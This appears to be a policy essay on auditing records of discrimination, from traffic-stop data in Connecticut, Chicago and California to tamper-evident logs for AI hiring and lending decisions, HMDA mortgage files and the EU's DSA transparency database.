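Governor Ned Lamont appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out whether troopers had acted deliberately. Her February 2024 report attributed the inaccurate data largely to data-entry mistakes and other mishaps (Newsday, 2024). The audit had identified 130 troopers with unusually many discrepancies. Daly concluded that six active troopers and one constable "may have falsified traffic stop data" (News 12 Connecticut, *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*). One of the troopers appeared to have entered verbal warnings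 as tickets to look more productive. Some of the other unmatched records were "town tickets" or non-moving violations, which the court database did not contain.

Lamont called the report a vindication of the State Police, and Barone took it as confirmation of the audit, but they were answering different questions. Barone had said that the records were false or inaccurate. Daly mostly agreed that many were inaccurate but disagreed with the suspicion that large numbers of troopers had lied. CT Mirror reported her two main conclusions, that the State Police had committed "significant failures" in following the racial-profiling law and that intentional falsification was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested.

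The State Police then ran their own investigation of 16 sworn members, 13 of them troopers, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, a press release from the state's public-safety department (DESPP). By June 2024 the investigation was complete and under administrative review. The oldest tickets in the audit were about ten years old by then, which would have made it hard to establish what went wrong with each one.

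Honest and dishonest errors can damage an analysis equally, but the type of error affects what a record is still useful for. A trooper who enters a warning as a ticket has still stopped a real driver, so the record is good evidence about who gets stopped, though not about who gets ticketed. An invented stop is bad evidence about both. A real ticket sent to the wrong database is good evidence about both, and an analyst who deleted every unmatched record would lose it.

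### How the failures came to light

In both states, people found the problem by comparing the official reports with a second record that the reporting officer did not control. Chicago officers fill in the form, which was checked against a dispatch log that they do not keep. A Connecticut trooper who reports a ticket cannot add a matching case to the court's database. Even the agencies that filed nothing could be identified only because Illinois had its own list of police agencies.

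Chicago's dispatch log and Connecticut's court records were also useful because they existed for other reasons. An officer who radios in a stop tells the dispatcher where to send help if something goes wrong, and a court needs a record of a ticket to collect the fine. The officer gains nothing comparable from filling in a form about possible discrimination.

The records used to check stop reports also have gaps. Chicago's dispatchers log calls from the public as well as stops, and *Chicago’s 911 system is missing critical data on police response times*, by the Investigative Project on Race and Equity, found that three in ten calls in 2026 had no police arrival time. Court records contain only tickets. About 8.6% of the stops in the Chicago police department's 2024 data led to a ticket, so a Connecticut-style audit could not have checked the other 91%.

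A second record is also useless until someone compares it with the first. Illinois could do this routinely by requiring each police agency to submit its dispatch total with its stop records. The state would then have seen at once that half of Chicago's stops were missing. A total would not be enough to catch Connecticut's problem, because the totals would still agree if officers omitted 100 real stops and invented 100 others. Finding both errors requires matching the records one by one, which is far easier if both databases use the same number for each stop.

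### What automatic logging repairs

Software can avoid many of these problems because it doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, lose a paper card or mistype a badge number. It can also send the same case number to every database that needs one, so auditors don't have to guess which records belong together.

Chicago's electronic system replaced the card, but officers still had to report stops themselves. The city could automate part of the process without new technology. Each radio call could open a stop record that would stay on a supervisor's list until the officer completed it or explained why no stop had taken place.

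An automatic log contains only what somebody has set it to record. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging relevant events, but a company still has to decide where in its software the logging happens. Suppose an employer's hiring program logs the score of everyone who applies through the company's website. A recruiter then uploads a spreadsheet of 600 applicants from a job fair. The program scores them through a different route that nobody connected to the log, so the log omits all 600, even though the entries it does contain are accurate.

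A company could also create gaps deliberately. If the log excludes tests, for example, the company could label live decisions as tests. An outsider who received the log would be no more likely to notice the gaps than the Illinois officials who received Chicago's stop data.

### What a hash chain can detect

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes or deletions. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function converts any piece of data into a short code, or fingerprint, and the same data always produce the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

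fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), entry(n))

Here H is the hash function and n is the entry's position in the log. Changing one entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

A toy version can be checked by hand. To get each fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the applicant's number and score, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Applicant 101 scores 72, so the first fingerprint is 101 + 72 = 173. Applicant 102 scores 65, so the next is 7 × 173 + 102 + 65 = 1,378, which shortens to 378. The table continues the chain and shows two ways the log could go wrong.

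| Applicant | Score | Fingerprint in the true log | After someone changes 102's score to 55 | If the program never logs 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 72 | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| 102 | 65 | 378 | 368 | 378 |
| 103 | 64 | 813 | 743 | No entry |
| 104 | 48 | 843 | 353 | 798 |

Suppose the cut-off is 60, and the employer rejected applicant 102 even though she scored 65. A manager later changes her score to 55 to make the rejection look justified. An auditor who recalculates her fingerprint gets 368, but the log contains 378, so the auditor can tell that the record was changed.

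A more careful manager would recalculate all the later fingerprints too. The altered log would then be consistent, but it would end in 353 instead of 843. To catch this, someone outside the company must already have a copy of the true final fingerprint. The company could send that day's final fingerprint every evening to a regulator, who could store it without seeing any applicant's data. The company could still alter the day's entries before sending the fingerprint, so a regulator worried about quick changes should ask for one every hour or every minute.

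The toy rule has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so the manager could easily find a second change that brought the last fingerprint back to 843. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

If the program never logs applicant 103, the chain ends in 798, the company sends 798 to the regulator, and every later check succeeds. If the company had logged her and then deleted the entry, the log would be the same, but the regulator would already have 843 and would know that something had changed. A hash chain can therefore reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that one was never made. It would stop Chicago police from altering a filed stop record undetected, but it would not reveal the 267,240 stops in 2025 for which officers filed no form.

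The missing number 103 might reveal the omission, but only if the numbers come from outside the log. A recruitment website could number each application on arrival, before the scoring program processes it. If the log numbers its own entries, the next applicant becomes 103 and there is no gap.

### Recording an action before it happens

A decision can also go unrecorded if a program acts before it writes the log entry. Suppose a program emails an applicant a rejection and logs it a second later. If the program crashes in between, the applicant has the rejection but the log has no record of it.

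Reversing the order prevents this. The program first writes "about to reject applicant 103" to the log and waits for confirmation that the entry is stored. It then sends the email and adds a second entry, "sent". A crash between the two entries leaves the first without the second, which an auditor can see and investigate. Databases have long used a similar method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

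The second entry is necessary because the first records only what the program was going to do. Without it, an auditor would count rejections the program never sent, much as the Connecticut database included tickets that troopers had never written.

A company can go further and require the log's confirmation before the system acts. The email system would send a rejection only with a valid receipt from the log, so switching off the log would also stop the rejections. The employer would then need the log to work for reasons unrelated to discrimination, just as an officer has a practical reason to radio in a stop.

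This protection covers only decisions that pass through the email system. A recruiter can still download the scores and write to applicants from a personal account, or never reply to them. The whole service also stops whenever the log fails. A short delay hardly matters in hiring, but a bank that checks card payments has to answer while the customer waits, so it will want permission to continue when the log is down. A regulator that grants this permission should require the bank to use another system to count the unlogged payments, and should check how often the exception occurs.

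### Second records for AI decisions

An AI log needs an equivalent of the dispatch log. Many companies already produce records that could serve as one, usually for billing or administration. The table lists some possibilities for hiring and lending.

| Second record | Who controls it | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills for each use of the program | Provider, but the deployer has a copy | Scores missing from the log | Includes tests and repeated runs; useless with a flat fee |
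| Activity records from the provider's servers | Provider | Use of the program through an unlogged route | The same company may keep both records |
| Applications received | Deployer, unless the provider stores them | Applicants with no decision record | May not show whether software scored them |
| Notices of decisions | Deployer sends them; applicants keep copies | Results missing from the log or different from it | Some applicants never get a notice |
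| Credit-report enquiries | Credit bureau | Loan applicants missing from a lender's log | Covers only applicants whose credit the lender checked |
| Test applications | Regulator | Omissions and false entries | Takes up the employer's time; the employer may recognise them |

If the law makes the provider keep the decision log, the provider's server records are a poor check on it, because the provider controls both. Its bills to the deployer are a better check, even though the provider issues those too. A provider that removed 600 applicants from the log would have to either remove them from the bill and lose the fees for scoring them, or leave them on the bill and give the deployer evidence that the log was incomplete.

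If the deployer keeps the log, the provider's bills and server records are an outside check on it, while the deployer's own application files are not. A legislature should therefore decide who must keep the log before it chooses which record to check it against. It should also find out where the application files are stored, because many employers manage applications with software that runs on the provider's servers. In that case the provider may control the log, the bills and the application files.

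Two records can differ even when nobody has hidden a decision. Flores described Chicago's forms and dispatch log as "almost two different data sets", and the same would often be true of a bill and a decision log. In the earlier example of Ana's rejection, two models produced 5,000 outputs about 4,000 applicants. A provider that charged for each output would bill for 5,000, while a log with one entry per applicant would correctly contain 4,000. The companies should have to explain such differences while the records still exist. Connecticut's auditors examined tickets up to nine years old, but a company that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have no older entries to compare.

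The provider and the deployer may both want to hide the same decisions, since a discrimination claim could harm both. The notice sent to the applicant is then especially valuable, because neither company can take it back. Each notice could include the number of its decision record, and the applicant could use a regulator's website to check that the record exists and shows the correct result. Chicago's police-misconduct agency has a weaker version of this safeguard. It often discovers unreported stops while investigating complaints, using GPS data and body-camera footage, but it usually learns of a stop only if the driver complains.

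Only a small share of applicants would need to check. If 10% of decisions were missing from the log and 50 randomly chosen applicants looked themselves up, the chance that all 50 would find their records is about 0.5% (0.9^50). If only 1% were missing, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record.

Real applicants would not check at random, however, because people who suspected discrimination would be more likely to look, and people the employer never answered would have no number to enter. A regulator could cover some of the second group by submitting applications from fictitious candidates, waiting for the employer to reply or ignore them, and then asking for their decision records.

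## Choosing the population for comparison

Even a complete and accurate record of stops cannot show on its own that police stop one group too often. If 12% of stops are of Black people, whether that is high depends on what share of the people police could have stopped were Black. Analysts therefore need a comparison population, called the benchmark, to use as the denominator of the stop rate. Police forms don't record the benchmark, so analysts have to get it from another source, and in California the police and the state have argued for years about which source to use.

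### How California computes a stop rate

The usual calculation divides a group's share of stops by its share of the benchmark population:

disparity ratio = share of stops ÷ share of benchmark

California's Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board (RIPA Board) compares each group's share of stops with its share of the state's residents. A ratio of 1 means that police stopped the group as often as its share of residents would predict. In 2024, officers recorded 612,443 of 5,065,428 stops, or 12.09%, as stops of Black people, who made up 5.31% of residents. The ratio is about 2.28, which the board reports as 127.87% more stops than expected. The ratio for white people was 0.96, so police stopped Black people about 2.4 times as often per resident as white people. In a July 2026 draft, the board reports a slightly higher excess for Black people in 2025, 131.69%.

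The result also depends on which stops go into the numerator. The board's own counts allow several versions for 2024.

| Stops counted | Black share of stops | Ratio to share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| All stops | 12.1% | 2.3 |
| Stops after a call from the public | 18.0% | 3.4 |
| Stops that officers initiated | 11.5% | 2.2 |
| Stops for traffic violations | 10.9% | 2.0 |

The disparity is largest in stops that began with a call from the public, so a small part of the statewide figure comes from callers rather than officers' choices. Counting only stops for traffic violations, the fairest group to compare with drivers, lowers the excess from 128% to about 105%.

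Even two benchmarks based on residents can produce quite different results. In a draft appendix, the RIPA Board (2020) compared each police department with its own city, and the highway patrol with the whole state. It then averaged those populations, giving more weight to agencies that made more stops. Many stops were in cities with a large Black population, which raised the expected Black share of stops from the statewide 5.51% to 6.61%. Black people accounted for 15.91% of stops in 2019, which was 189% higher than the statewide benchmark and 141% higher than the weighted one.

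### Whom the census miscounts

Using residents as the benchmark assumes that every resident is equally likely to meet an officer who has a reason to stop them. Withrow (2023), in *Racial & Identity Profiling Advisory Board 2022 Annual Report A Critical Analysis*, gives the example of a 35-year-old Hispanic delivery driver and his 89-year-old grandfather. The census counts each man once, but the younger man drives all day and his grandfather hardly drives at all.

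Commuters and other visitors cause a different error, because they use a town's roads without appearing in its census. Townsend's *Measuring What Matters in Traffic Stop Analysis* reports that only 56% of the people Riverside police ticketed in 2024 gave an address in the city. Suppose a town's residents are 10% Black, but 44% of the drivers on its roads come from elsewhere, and 30% of those visitors are Black. Black people then make up about 19% of drivers (0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 30%). Officers who picked cars at random would stop Black drivers almost twice as often as expected from the census.

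Counting non-drivers can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Black households in the United States are more likely than white ones to have no car, so Black people's share of the census population may be larger than their share of the traffic, which would make a real disparity look smaller.

It is hard to tell from the stop data which of these errors matters most. The RIPA Board's *Annual Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) notes that police in counties with higher median incomes tended to stop Black people at a higher rate. Officers there may treat Black drivers as outsiders, or many Black drivers may commute in from poorer counties. Comparing stops with the resident population cannot distinguish between these explanations.

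For driving time alone to explain the disparity in 2024 traffic stops, Black Californians would have to drive about 2.2 times as much per person as everyone else, which is hard to believe. But smaller differences multiply, so if Black residents drove 30% more, on roads with 30% more patrols, and had 30% more violations such as expired registration, they would also be stopped about 2.2 times as often (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). Nobody has shown that these differences exist in California, but census data can't rule them out.

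### The police objection and the board's answer

Withrow, a criminologist and former state trooper, wrote his critique for the police organisation PORAC. He says it is simply false to assume that the people police stop should resemble the people who live nearby. He also objected that only 18 agencies had supplied data, but that no longer applies, since the 2024 figures come from 533 agencies.

Townsend, a Riverside police captain, argues that the choice of benchmark can determine the result. In one study he cites, the disparity between Black and white drivers was 800% when researchers compared stops with the census, but 58% when they used the race of homicide victims. In another, the disparity mostly disappeared when researchers used arrests and victims' descriptions of suspects.

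These alternatives are worse than the census for judging traffic stops. Most of California's stops begin with a traffic violation, and a group's share of murder victims has no obvious connection with its share of traffic violations. Arrests also depend partly on police choices. If officers single out one group for stops, they will probably arrest more of its members too, and those arrests will make the stops look justified.

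The RIPA Board has conceded some of the criticism without changing its method. Its *2022 RIPA Report Executive Summary* (2022) said that the board compared stops with residents "to provide context", and reported other tests alongside that comparison. In a footnote to the July 2026 draft, the board admits that where police stop people may be unrelated to where those people live, and that the data may include the same person several times. It defends the method as common in research. PORAC complains that the board never contacted it about Withrow's critique.

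The board's reports still describe Black people as stopped more often than "expected", which is too strong because census data can't establish how many stops to expect from unbiased officers. Comparing stops with the census does show how heavily they fall on a community, which matters even if no officer is biased. Townsend points out that many departments send officers to the areas with the most crime or crashes, which often have more minority residents. Where this happens, residents face more stops and may reasonably ask whether the policy is worth it.

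A census benchmark is also better for tracking changes over time, because commuting and car ownership usually change slowly. PPIC's *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed?* found that the gap between Black and white people's stops per 100,000 residents fell by 57% at the police departments it studied. A steady error in the denominator would not produce this fall, but a growing number of unreported stops, as in Chicago, could.

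### Crashes and roadside counts

To find out whether officers treat similar drivers differently, analysts need to know who was driving. According to PORAC's *Press Release Proving Racial Profiling Whitepaper*, researchers still have no reliable way to estimate the driving population. The outcome test doesn't require this estimate, but it tests searches, not stops. Several methods estimate the driving population more accurately than the census does.

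One method uses two-car crashes to estimate who is on the road. A careless driver hits whoever happens to be in the way, so the drivers who were not at fault should be roughly a random sample of the traffic. People who drive more are more likely to be hit, so the sample also reflects how much people drive. Withrow credits the Washington State Patrol with introducing the method to research on racial profiling in 2001.

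The assumption is reasonable but not exact, since a cautious driver avoids some crashes that a distracted one would not. Crashes also happen most at busy junctions, while officers may make stops on quiet streets late at night. The samples are often small, too. If a county has 400 suitable crashes in a year and 80 of the drivers not at fault are Black, the estimated Black share of traffic is 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If 23% of the drivers police stopped were Black, an analyst could not tell whether police were stopping too many Black drivers.

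Researchers can also observe traffic directly. In the early 1990s, the psychologist John Lamberth sent observers to the New Jersey Turnpike to record drivers' race and whether they were speeding. A later team photographed drivers there and measured their speed automatically. This method can produce the right benchmark, the drivers an officer could lawfully have stopped. But it is expensive, covers only a few places, and relies on someone judging the race of drivers passing at 65 miles an hour.

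### Daylight and darkness

The Stanford team's comparison of stops in daylight and darkness, often called the veil-of-darkness test, doesn't require an estimate of who is on the road. At 6:30 in the evening it is light in June and dark in December. If roughly the same people drive at that time all year, the racial mix of stops should not depend on the light unless officers are acting on the race of drivers they can see.

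Suppose police make 1,000 stops around 6:30 in daylight, 300 of them of Black drivers, and 1,000 at the same time of day in the dark, 250 of them of Black drivers. The five-point drop suggests that some of the daylight stops happened because officers could see the driver's race. Analysts usually estimate the drop with an equation of this form:

chance that the stopped driver is Black = a + b × (1 if dark, 0 if light) + adjustments

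In its 2020 draft appendix, the RIPA Board used only officer-initiated stops for traffic violations. It excluded stops made just after sunset, when it is neither fully light nor fully dark, and adjusted for the officer, day, month and time of day in 15-minute intervals.

The board's 2022 report found that darkness lowered the rates at which police stopped Black and Hispanic people relative to white people, much as the Stanford team had found nationally. Withrow (2023) complains in *Summary Comparison of the 2022 & 2023 Annual Reports* that the board dropped the test from its next report without explanation. The complaint is fair, because the test was the board's best reply to the objection that residents are not the same as drivers.

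The board had itself listed the test's weaknesses, several of which would hide bias. Street lights let officers see drivers at night, and where officers can't see the driver, they may guess the driver's race from the car or the neighbourhood. Black drivers who fear being singled out may drive more carefully in daylight, which would reduce their daytime stops. If poorer drivers are more likely to be Black and to have broken headlights, which officers notice mainly after dark, Black drivers' share of night-time stops will rise.

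Seasonal changes in traffic could skew the result in either direction, since June traffic may include tourists who aren't there in December. The test also covers only the hours around dusk and dawn, and it doesn't show how many stops were biased. A clear drop after dark is therefore useful evidence of bias, but the absence of one is weak evidence that police are fair.

### Phone data in Chicago

Phone location data can show which neighbourhoods a road's users come from. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) used such data on about 46 million trips in Chicago. The data didn't include race, so they estimated it from the racial makeup of the area where each phone's owner seemed to live. A trip by someone from a neighbourhood that is 60% Black would count as six-tenths of a Black driver's trip. Adding up the trips on each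 street in this way gave an estimate of the racial makeup of its users.

The city's speed cameras provided a check because they ticket any car that exceeds the limit by a set amount, whoever is driving. If police stopped Black drivers more often only because those drivers sped more, they should have received more camera tickets too. On streets where about half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. They were therefore about 2.3 times as likely as other drivers to be stopped by police, or twice as likely if the benchmark is camera tickets instead of trips.

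The estimate assumes that the people who drive out of a neighbourhood have the same racial mix as the people who live in it. That will often be wrong for a single street, but it is unlikely to produce a gap this large across a whole city. A more serious limitation is that the cameras, which Chicago puts near schools and parks, detect only speeding, while police also stop people for faulty lights and missing plates. If Black drivers' cars have more of these faults, that could explain part of the difference, although officers can choose which faults to ignore.

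### Lyft's records in Florida

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used much better data. The ride-hailing company Lyft tracks its drivers' phones closely enough to calculate their speed. The study combined these records with speeding tickets for 222,838 drivers in Florida, which made it possible to compare people who drove at the same speed, including the many who sped without getting a ticket.

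Minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a ticket than white drivers traveling at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The team found no sign that differences in crash rates or repeat offending explained this. Withrow had found that California's form omits speed, and that it records driving at 80 in a 70 zone as the same kind of violation as driving at 30 in a 20 zone outside a school.

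The study covers only Lyft drivers and only speeding. A ticket also reflects two decisions, to stop the car and to issue a ticket instead of a warning, and the result could come from either. But the study largely answers PORAC's claim that no reliable benchmark exists, at least for these drivers and this offence.

The Florida study took its numerator from public records and its denominator from Lyft's private log. Lyft had collected the data to run its business, just as driverless-car companies log the miles their cars drive and can use them to calculate crash rates. No traffic-stop law would have produced Lyft's data. One member of the team, John List, had been Lyft's chief economist, and researchers without such a close connection could not have made the same comparison.

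### Records that begin with the stop

The missing denominator also affects studies of what happens after a stop. Analysts who want to know whether police use force more readily against minorities usually divide uses of force by stops. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this can give the wrong answer if officers were biased in choosing whom to stop.

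Suppose officers see 100 white people and 100 minority people who are behaving in the same ways.

| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 100 | 100 |
| People stopped | 10 | 30 |
| People subjected to force | 5 | 7 |
| Force per stop | 50% | 23% |
| Force per person seen | 5% | 7% |

Officers are more likely to use force on a minority person they see than on a white person they see. The police file makes it look as if they are twice as likely to use force on white people, because it contains only the stops.

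This can happen if officers stop white people only for serious matters but also stop minority people for trivial ones. Suppose 10 of the 30 minority stops were serious and 20 were trivial, and officers used force in six of the serious stops and one of the trivial ones. Officers then used force in 60% of the serious stops of minority people and 50% of those of white people. The 20 trivial stops, which would not have happened to white people, lowered the overall rate for minority people to 23%.

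Adjusting for the details in the file doesn't necessarily fix this, because officers may not have recorded what made a stop serious or trivial. Knox and colleagues instead calculate a range for the true effect of race, given an assumption about what share of the stops of minority civilians would not have happened to a white person. In the table, that share is two-thirds. They applied the method to records of pedestrian stops in New York and found that the usual calculation could severely understate bias in the use of force.

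Two replies accept the problem but disagree about how much it rules out. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, point out that researchers often ask a narrower question, such as whether prosecutors treat arrested people equally. If the file contains everything relevant that the prosecutor knew, two defendants with identical files are comparable, even if the police were biased in arresting them. Knox and colleagues answered that biased arrests would make such defendants differ in ways the file omits, so the condition would hold only by coincidence. The condition seems much easier to accept for a prosecutor who works mainly from a written file than for an officer who saw and spoke to the driver.

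Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, recommend a ratio that includes the decision to stop:

ratio of force per person seen = ratio of force per stop × ratio of stop rates

In the table, this is (23.3 ÷ 50) × (30 ÷ 10) = 1.4, which matches 7% divided by 5%. When they applied it to the New York data, they too found that looking only at stops could greatly understate the disparity. The method is simple, but the stop rates need a denominator, so an analyst must still choose between census, crash and phone data.

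### Software can log the cases it leaves alone

An officer who watches 500 cars pass and stops three of them files three records and isn't expected to document the other 497. A bank's fraud program that checks 500 payments and blocks three can log all 500 with almost no extra work. An analyst can then divide blocked payments by checked payments for each group of customers to get an exact rate, without estimating who might have made a payment.

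A logging law should therefore require an entry for every case the system considers, including those in which it does nothing. The EU's minimum list for facial recognition covers only the faces that produced a match, so it repeats the main flaw of police records.

A random sample of non-events is usually enough, and keeping every one in full could do harm. A face-scanning system that stored the faces of a million passers-by to show that it had treated them fairly would seriously threaten their privacy. If the system kept a random one in every 1,000 unmatched faces, an analyst could multiply each group's count by 1,000 to estimate how many unmatched faces from that group it had scanned. The log would have to state the sampling rate, and the company would still have to protect the faces it kept.

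Full logging also makes one reply to Knox and colleagues more convincing. That reply, from Gaebler and colleagues, depends on the file containing everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and a program's log can meet that condition far more easily than a police form can.

The law would have to define when the system has considered someone. A recruiter's search tool might rank 50,000 profiles and display the best 50. If the log begins with the 50, it omits nearly everyone the software turned down. An application form might also reject people who answer "no" to a question about night shifts before their applications reach the scoring program. The log should begin at the first automatic step, even if another company runs it.

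Counting people and counting cases can also give different rates. The RIPA Board can't tell whether its data include one driver 12 times, and a hiring log has the same problem if one person applies for 40 jobs. The problem is easier to solve in software, because the company can give each applicant a code that stays the same across applications.

### People the software never considered

A hiring program cannot log someone who never applied, and other software may have influenced who did. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job advertisements on Facebook and asked for the same broad audience each time. Facebook's system showed the ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, and the ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85% female. An employer in either industry could have treated every applicant equally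 and still hired mostly one sex.

Suppose a warehouse advertises online in an area where 10,000 women and 10,000 men are qualified and looking for work.

| Stage | Women | Men | Who can count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and looking for work | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nobody exactly; surveys give an estimate |
| Saw the advertisement | 2,000 | 6,000 | Advertising platform |
| Applied | 200 | 600 | Employer |
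| Passed by the screening program | 80 | 180 | Employer or provider |

The screening program's complete log shows that 40% of the women and 30% of the men it screened passed. But among all qualified people looking for work, 0.8% of women and 1.8% of men passed, so men were more than twice as likely to pass. The main cause is that the advertising system showed the job to three times as many men as women, which no change to the screening program's log would reveal.

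Differences in who applies can also hide what the screening program does. Suppose the platform showed the advertisement mostly to women who had worked in warehouses, but to men regardless of experience. Then 120 of the 200 women who applied have warehouse experience, compared with 180 of the 600 men.

| Applicants | Women passed | Men passed |
|---|---|---|
| With warehouse experience | 75 of 120 (63%) | 135 of 180 (75%) |
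| Without it | 5 of 80 (6%) | 45 of 420 (11%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

The program passes men more often than women in both groups, yet women have the higher overall rate because more of the women who applied had experience. As in the example of police force, a biased first step changes who reaches the second, so the totals for the second step show the bias in the wrong direction. The hiring log contains the applicants' experience, so an analyst can separate the two groups, whereas a police analyst often can't separate serious stops from trivial ones.

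To detect the first problem, the law would have to cover the advertising platform as well. The platform could report how many women and men saw each job advertisement, and label those counts with the vacancy number from the employer's log. It would not need to name anyone, but it might have to estimate some users' sex and would certainly have to estimate most users' race.

The first row of the table would still be an estimate, because no company has a log of everyone who wants a job. American courts have argued over such estimates for decades. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a school district's teachers should be compared with the qualified teachers in the local labour market, not with the district's pupils. The two sides then disagreed about whether that market included the city of St. Louis. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers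 with the city included and 5.7% without it. They made up 3.7% of the district's recent hires, which looked like strong evidence of discrimination when compared with 15.4% and much weaker evidence when compared with 5.7%.

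## Decision-level disclosure that companies already make

Since 1990, US federal law has required mortgage lenders to file a record of each application, so analysts who study lending don't have to estimate who applied. Online platforms in the European Union must file a record each time they restrict something a user posted, and companies that make or run automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the US government. Governments can therefore make private firms hand over individual records in bulk. Outsiders still have trouble finding unfair treatment in these records, for different reasons in each case.

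### One row for each mortgage application

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975, after residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complained that banks would not lend there. At first lenders reported only totals for each neighbourhood. A 1989 amendment required lenders to report every application separately, with the applicant's race, sex and income, and the lender's decision.

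Lenders file a row for each application, whether they approve it, deny it or close it as incomplete, or the applicant withdraws it. They also file a row for each loan they buy from another lender. The smallest lenders are exempt, and some small banks may leave out many of the newer fields.

Since 2018, those newer fields have included the applicant's credit score, the share of income that goes to debt payments, and the value of the property. Lenders must also report the name and result of any automated underwriting system they used, which is a program that reads an application and recommends whether to lend. The best-known systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

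The full record therefore lists the program's recommendation separately from the lender's decision. Suppose the program recommends approving 90 of 100 Black applicants and 90 of 100 white applicants, and the lender then approves 80 of the Black applicants and 90 of the white applicants. An analyst could see from this record that the gap arose after the program made its recommendations, which few other records of automated decisions would show.

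Lenders send their files to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Most file once a year, but those with at least 60,000 applications and loans file quarterly, according to Orrick's *CFPB launches 2025 HMDA database platform* (2026). The bureau publishes an edited version of the files. The public once had to ask each lender for its file, as the CFPB's *2025 HMDA data on mortgage lending now available* explains, but can now download every lender's rows at once.

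HMDA reporting was still running normally in 2026. About 4,768 institutions supplied data for 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *2025 HMDA modified loan application register data published* (2026). The number for 2024 was slightly higher, at 4,898, according to Reg Report's *Bureau follows law, makes 2024 loan level data under HMDA available* (2025).

### The credit scores that the public cannot see

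The CFPB removes several fields before it publishes the data, including the property's address, the exact dates and the credit score. It also rounds loan amounts and puts ages into bands. The public can see which underwriting program a lender used but not what the program recommended, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison between the program's recommendations and the lender's decisions.

The bureau's reason is privacy. County offices keep public records of mortgages, with the borrower's name, the lender and the amount. Someone could match those records to rows in the mortgage file and learn a neighbour's credit score. The risk is much smaller for rejected applicants, since no mortgage was recorded in their names.

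Leaving out the score makes it hard to interpret a difference in denial rates. A lender that denies 5% of applicants with higher scores and 30% of those with lower scores, whatever their race, will still deny Black applicants at a higher rate than other applicants if a larger share of them have lower scores.

| Applicants | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 40 of 800 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
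| Lower scores | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 175 of 1,000 (17.5%) |

An analyst with the public file would see only the last row and could adjust it for income and debts, but not for the scores. A lender that did treat Black applicants worse could produce the same totals.

Lenders have made this argument since application-level data first became available. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston looked at applications from 1990 and found that local lenders had denied about 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. Bankers replied that the data omitted credit histories, so the economists asked lenders for 38 more details about each application in a large sample. After accounting for these details, they estimated that lenders would have denied about 17% of minority applicants with the same finances and properties as the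 white applicants, compared with 11% of the white applicants. The missing details explained most of the original gap, but about a third of it remained.

In 2021 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, analysed more than two million applications from the public file for 2019. It found that lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances, and 40% more likely to deny Latino applicants. The analysis could not include credit scores because the government would not release them, and trade groups for banks and mortgage lenders objected to the omission.

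Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three Federal Reserve economists with access to the confidential file, reported in 2022 that credit scores and other measures of risk explained most of the racial gap in denials. The remaining gap was one to two percentage points, and they attributed at least some of it to risks that even that file doesn't record.

These results differ less than they appear to, because The Markup's figures are relative. If a lender denies 5% of white applicants, an 80% higher rate for similar Black applicants is 9%, a gap of four percentage points. Four points is still much more than one or two, and the Federal Reserve's estimate deserves more weight because it includes the scores. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but publishing scores in wide bands, as the bureau already does with ages, would let them check it roughly with less loss of privacy than publishing exact scores.

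A denial can also be unfair even when a credit score explains it, because scores may underestimate how reliably one group repays. Checking this requires repayment records, which the mortgage file lacks. In the 1990s, researchers used separate data on government-insured mortgages and found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. By Becker's reasoning, Black borrowers would default less often if lenders were holding Black applicants to a higher standard. But the researchers compared average default rates, so their result had the same weakness as a comparison of average hit rates.

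### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, requires platforms to send a user a "statement of reasons" for restricting what the user has posted. The duty applies when a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find, stops payments for it or suspends the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's own rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the platform must also send a copy of the statement, without personal data, to a public database. Small companies are exempt.

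The Digital Services Act requires the routine delivery of records that the AI Act lacks. Platforms must file whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, and anyone can download the results. This is also the closest existing equivalent to bulk logging of automated decisions. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. That is about 21 million a day, more than 400 times the number of drivers US police stop each day. The platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

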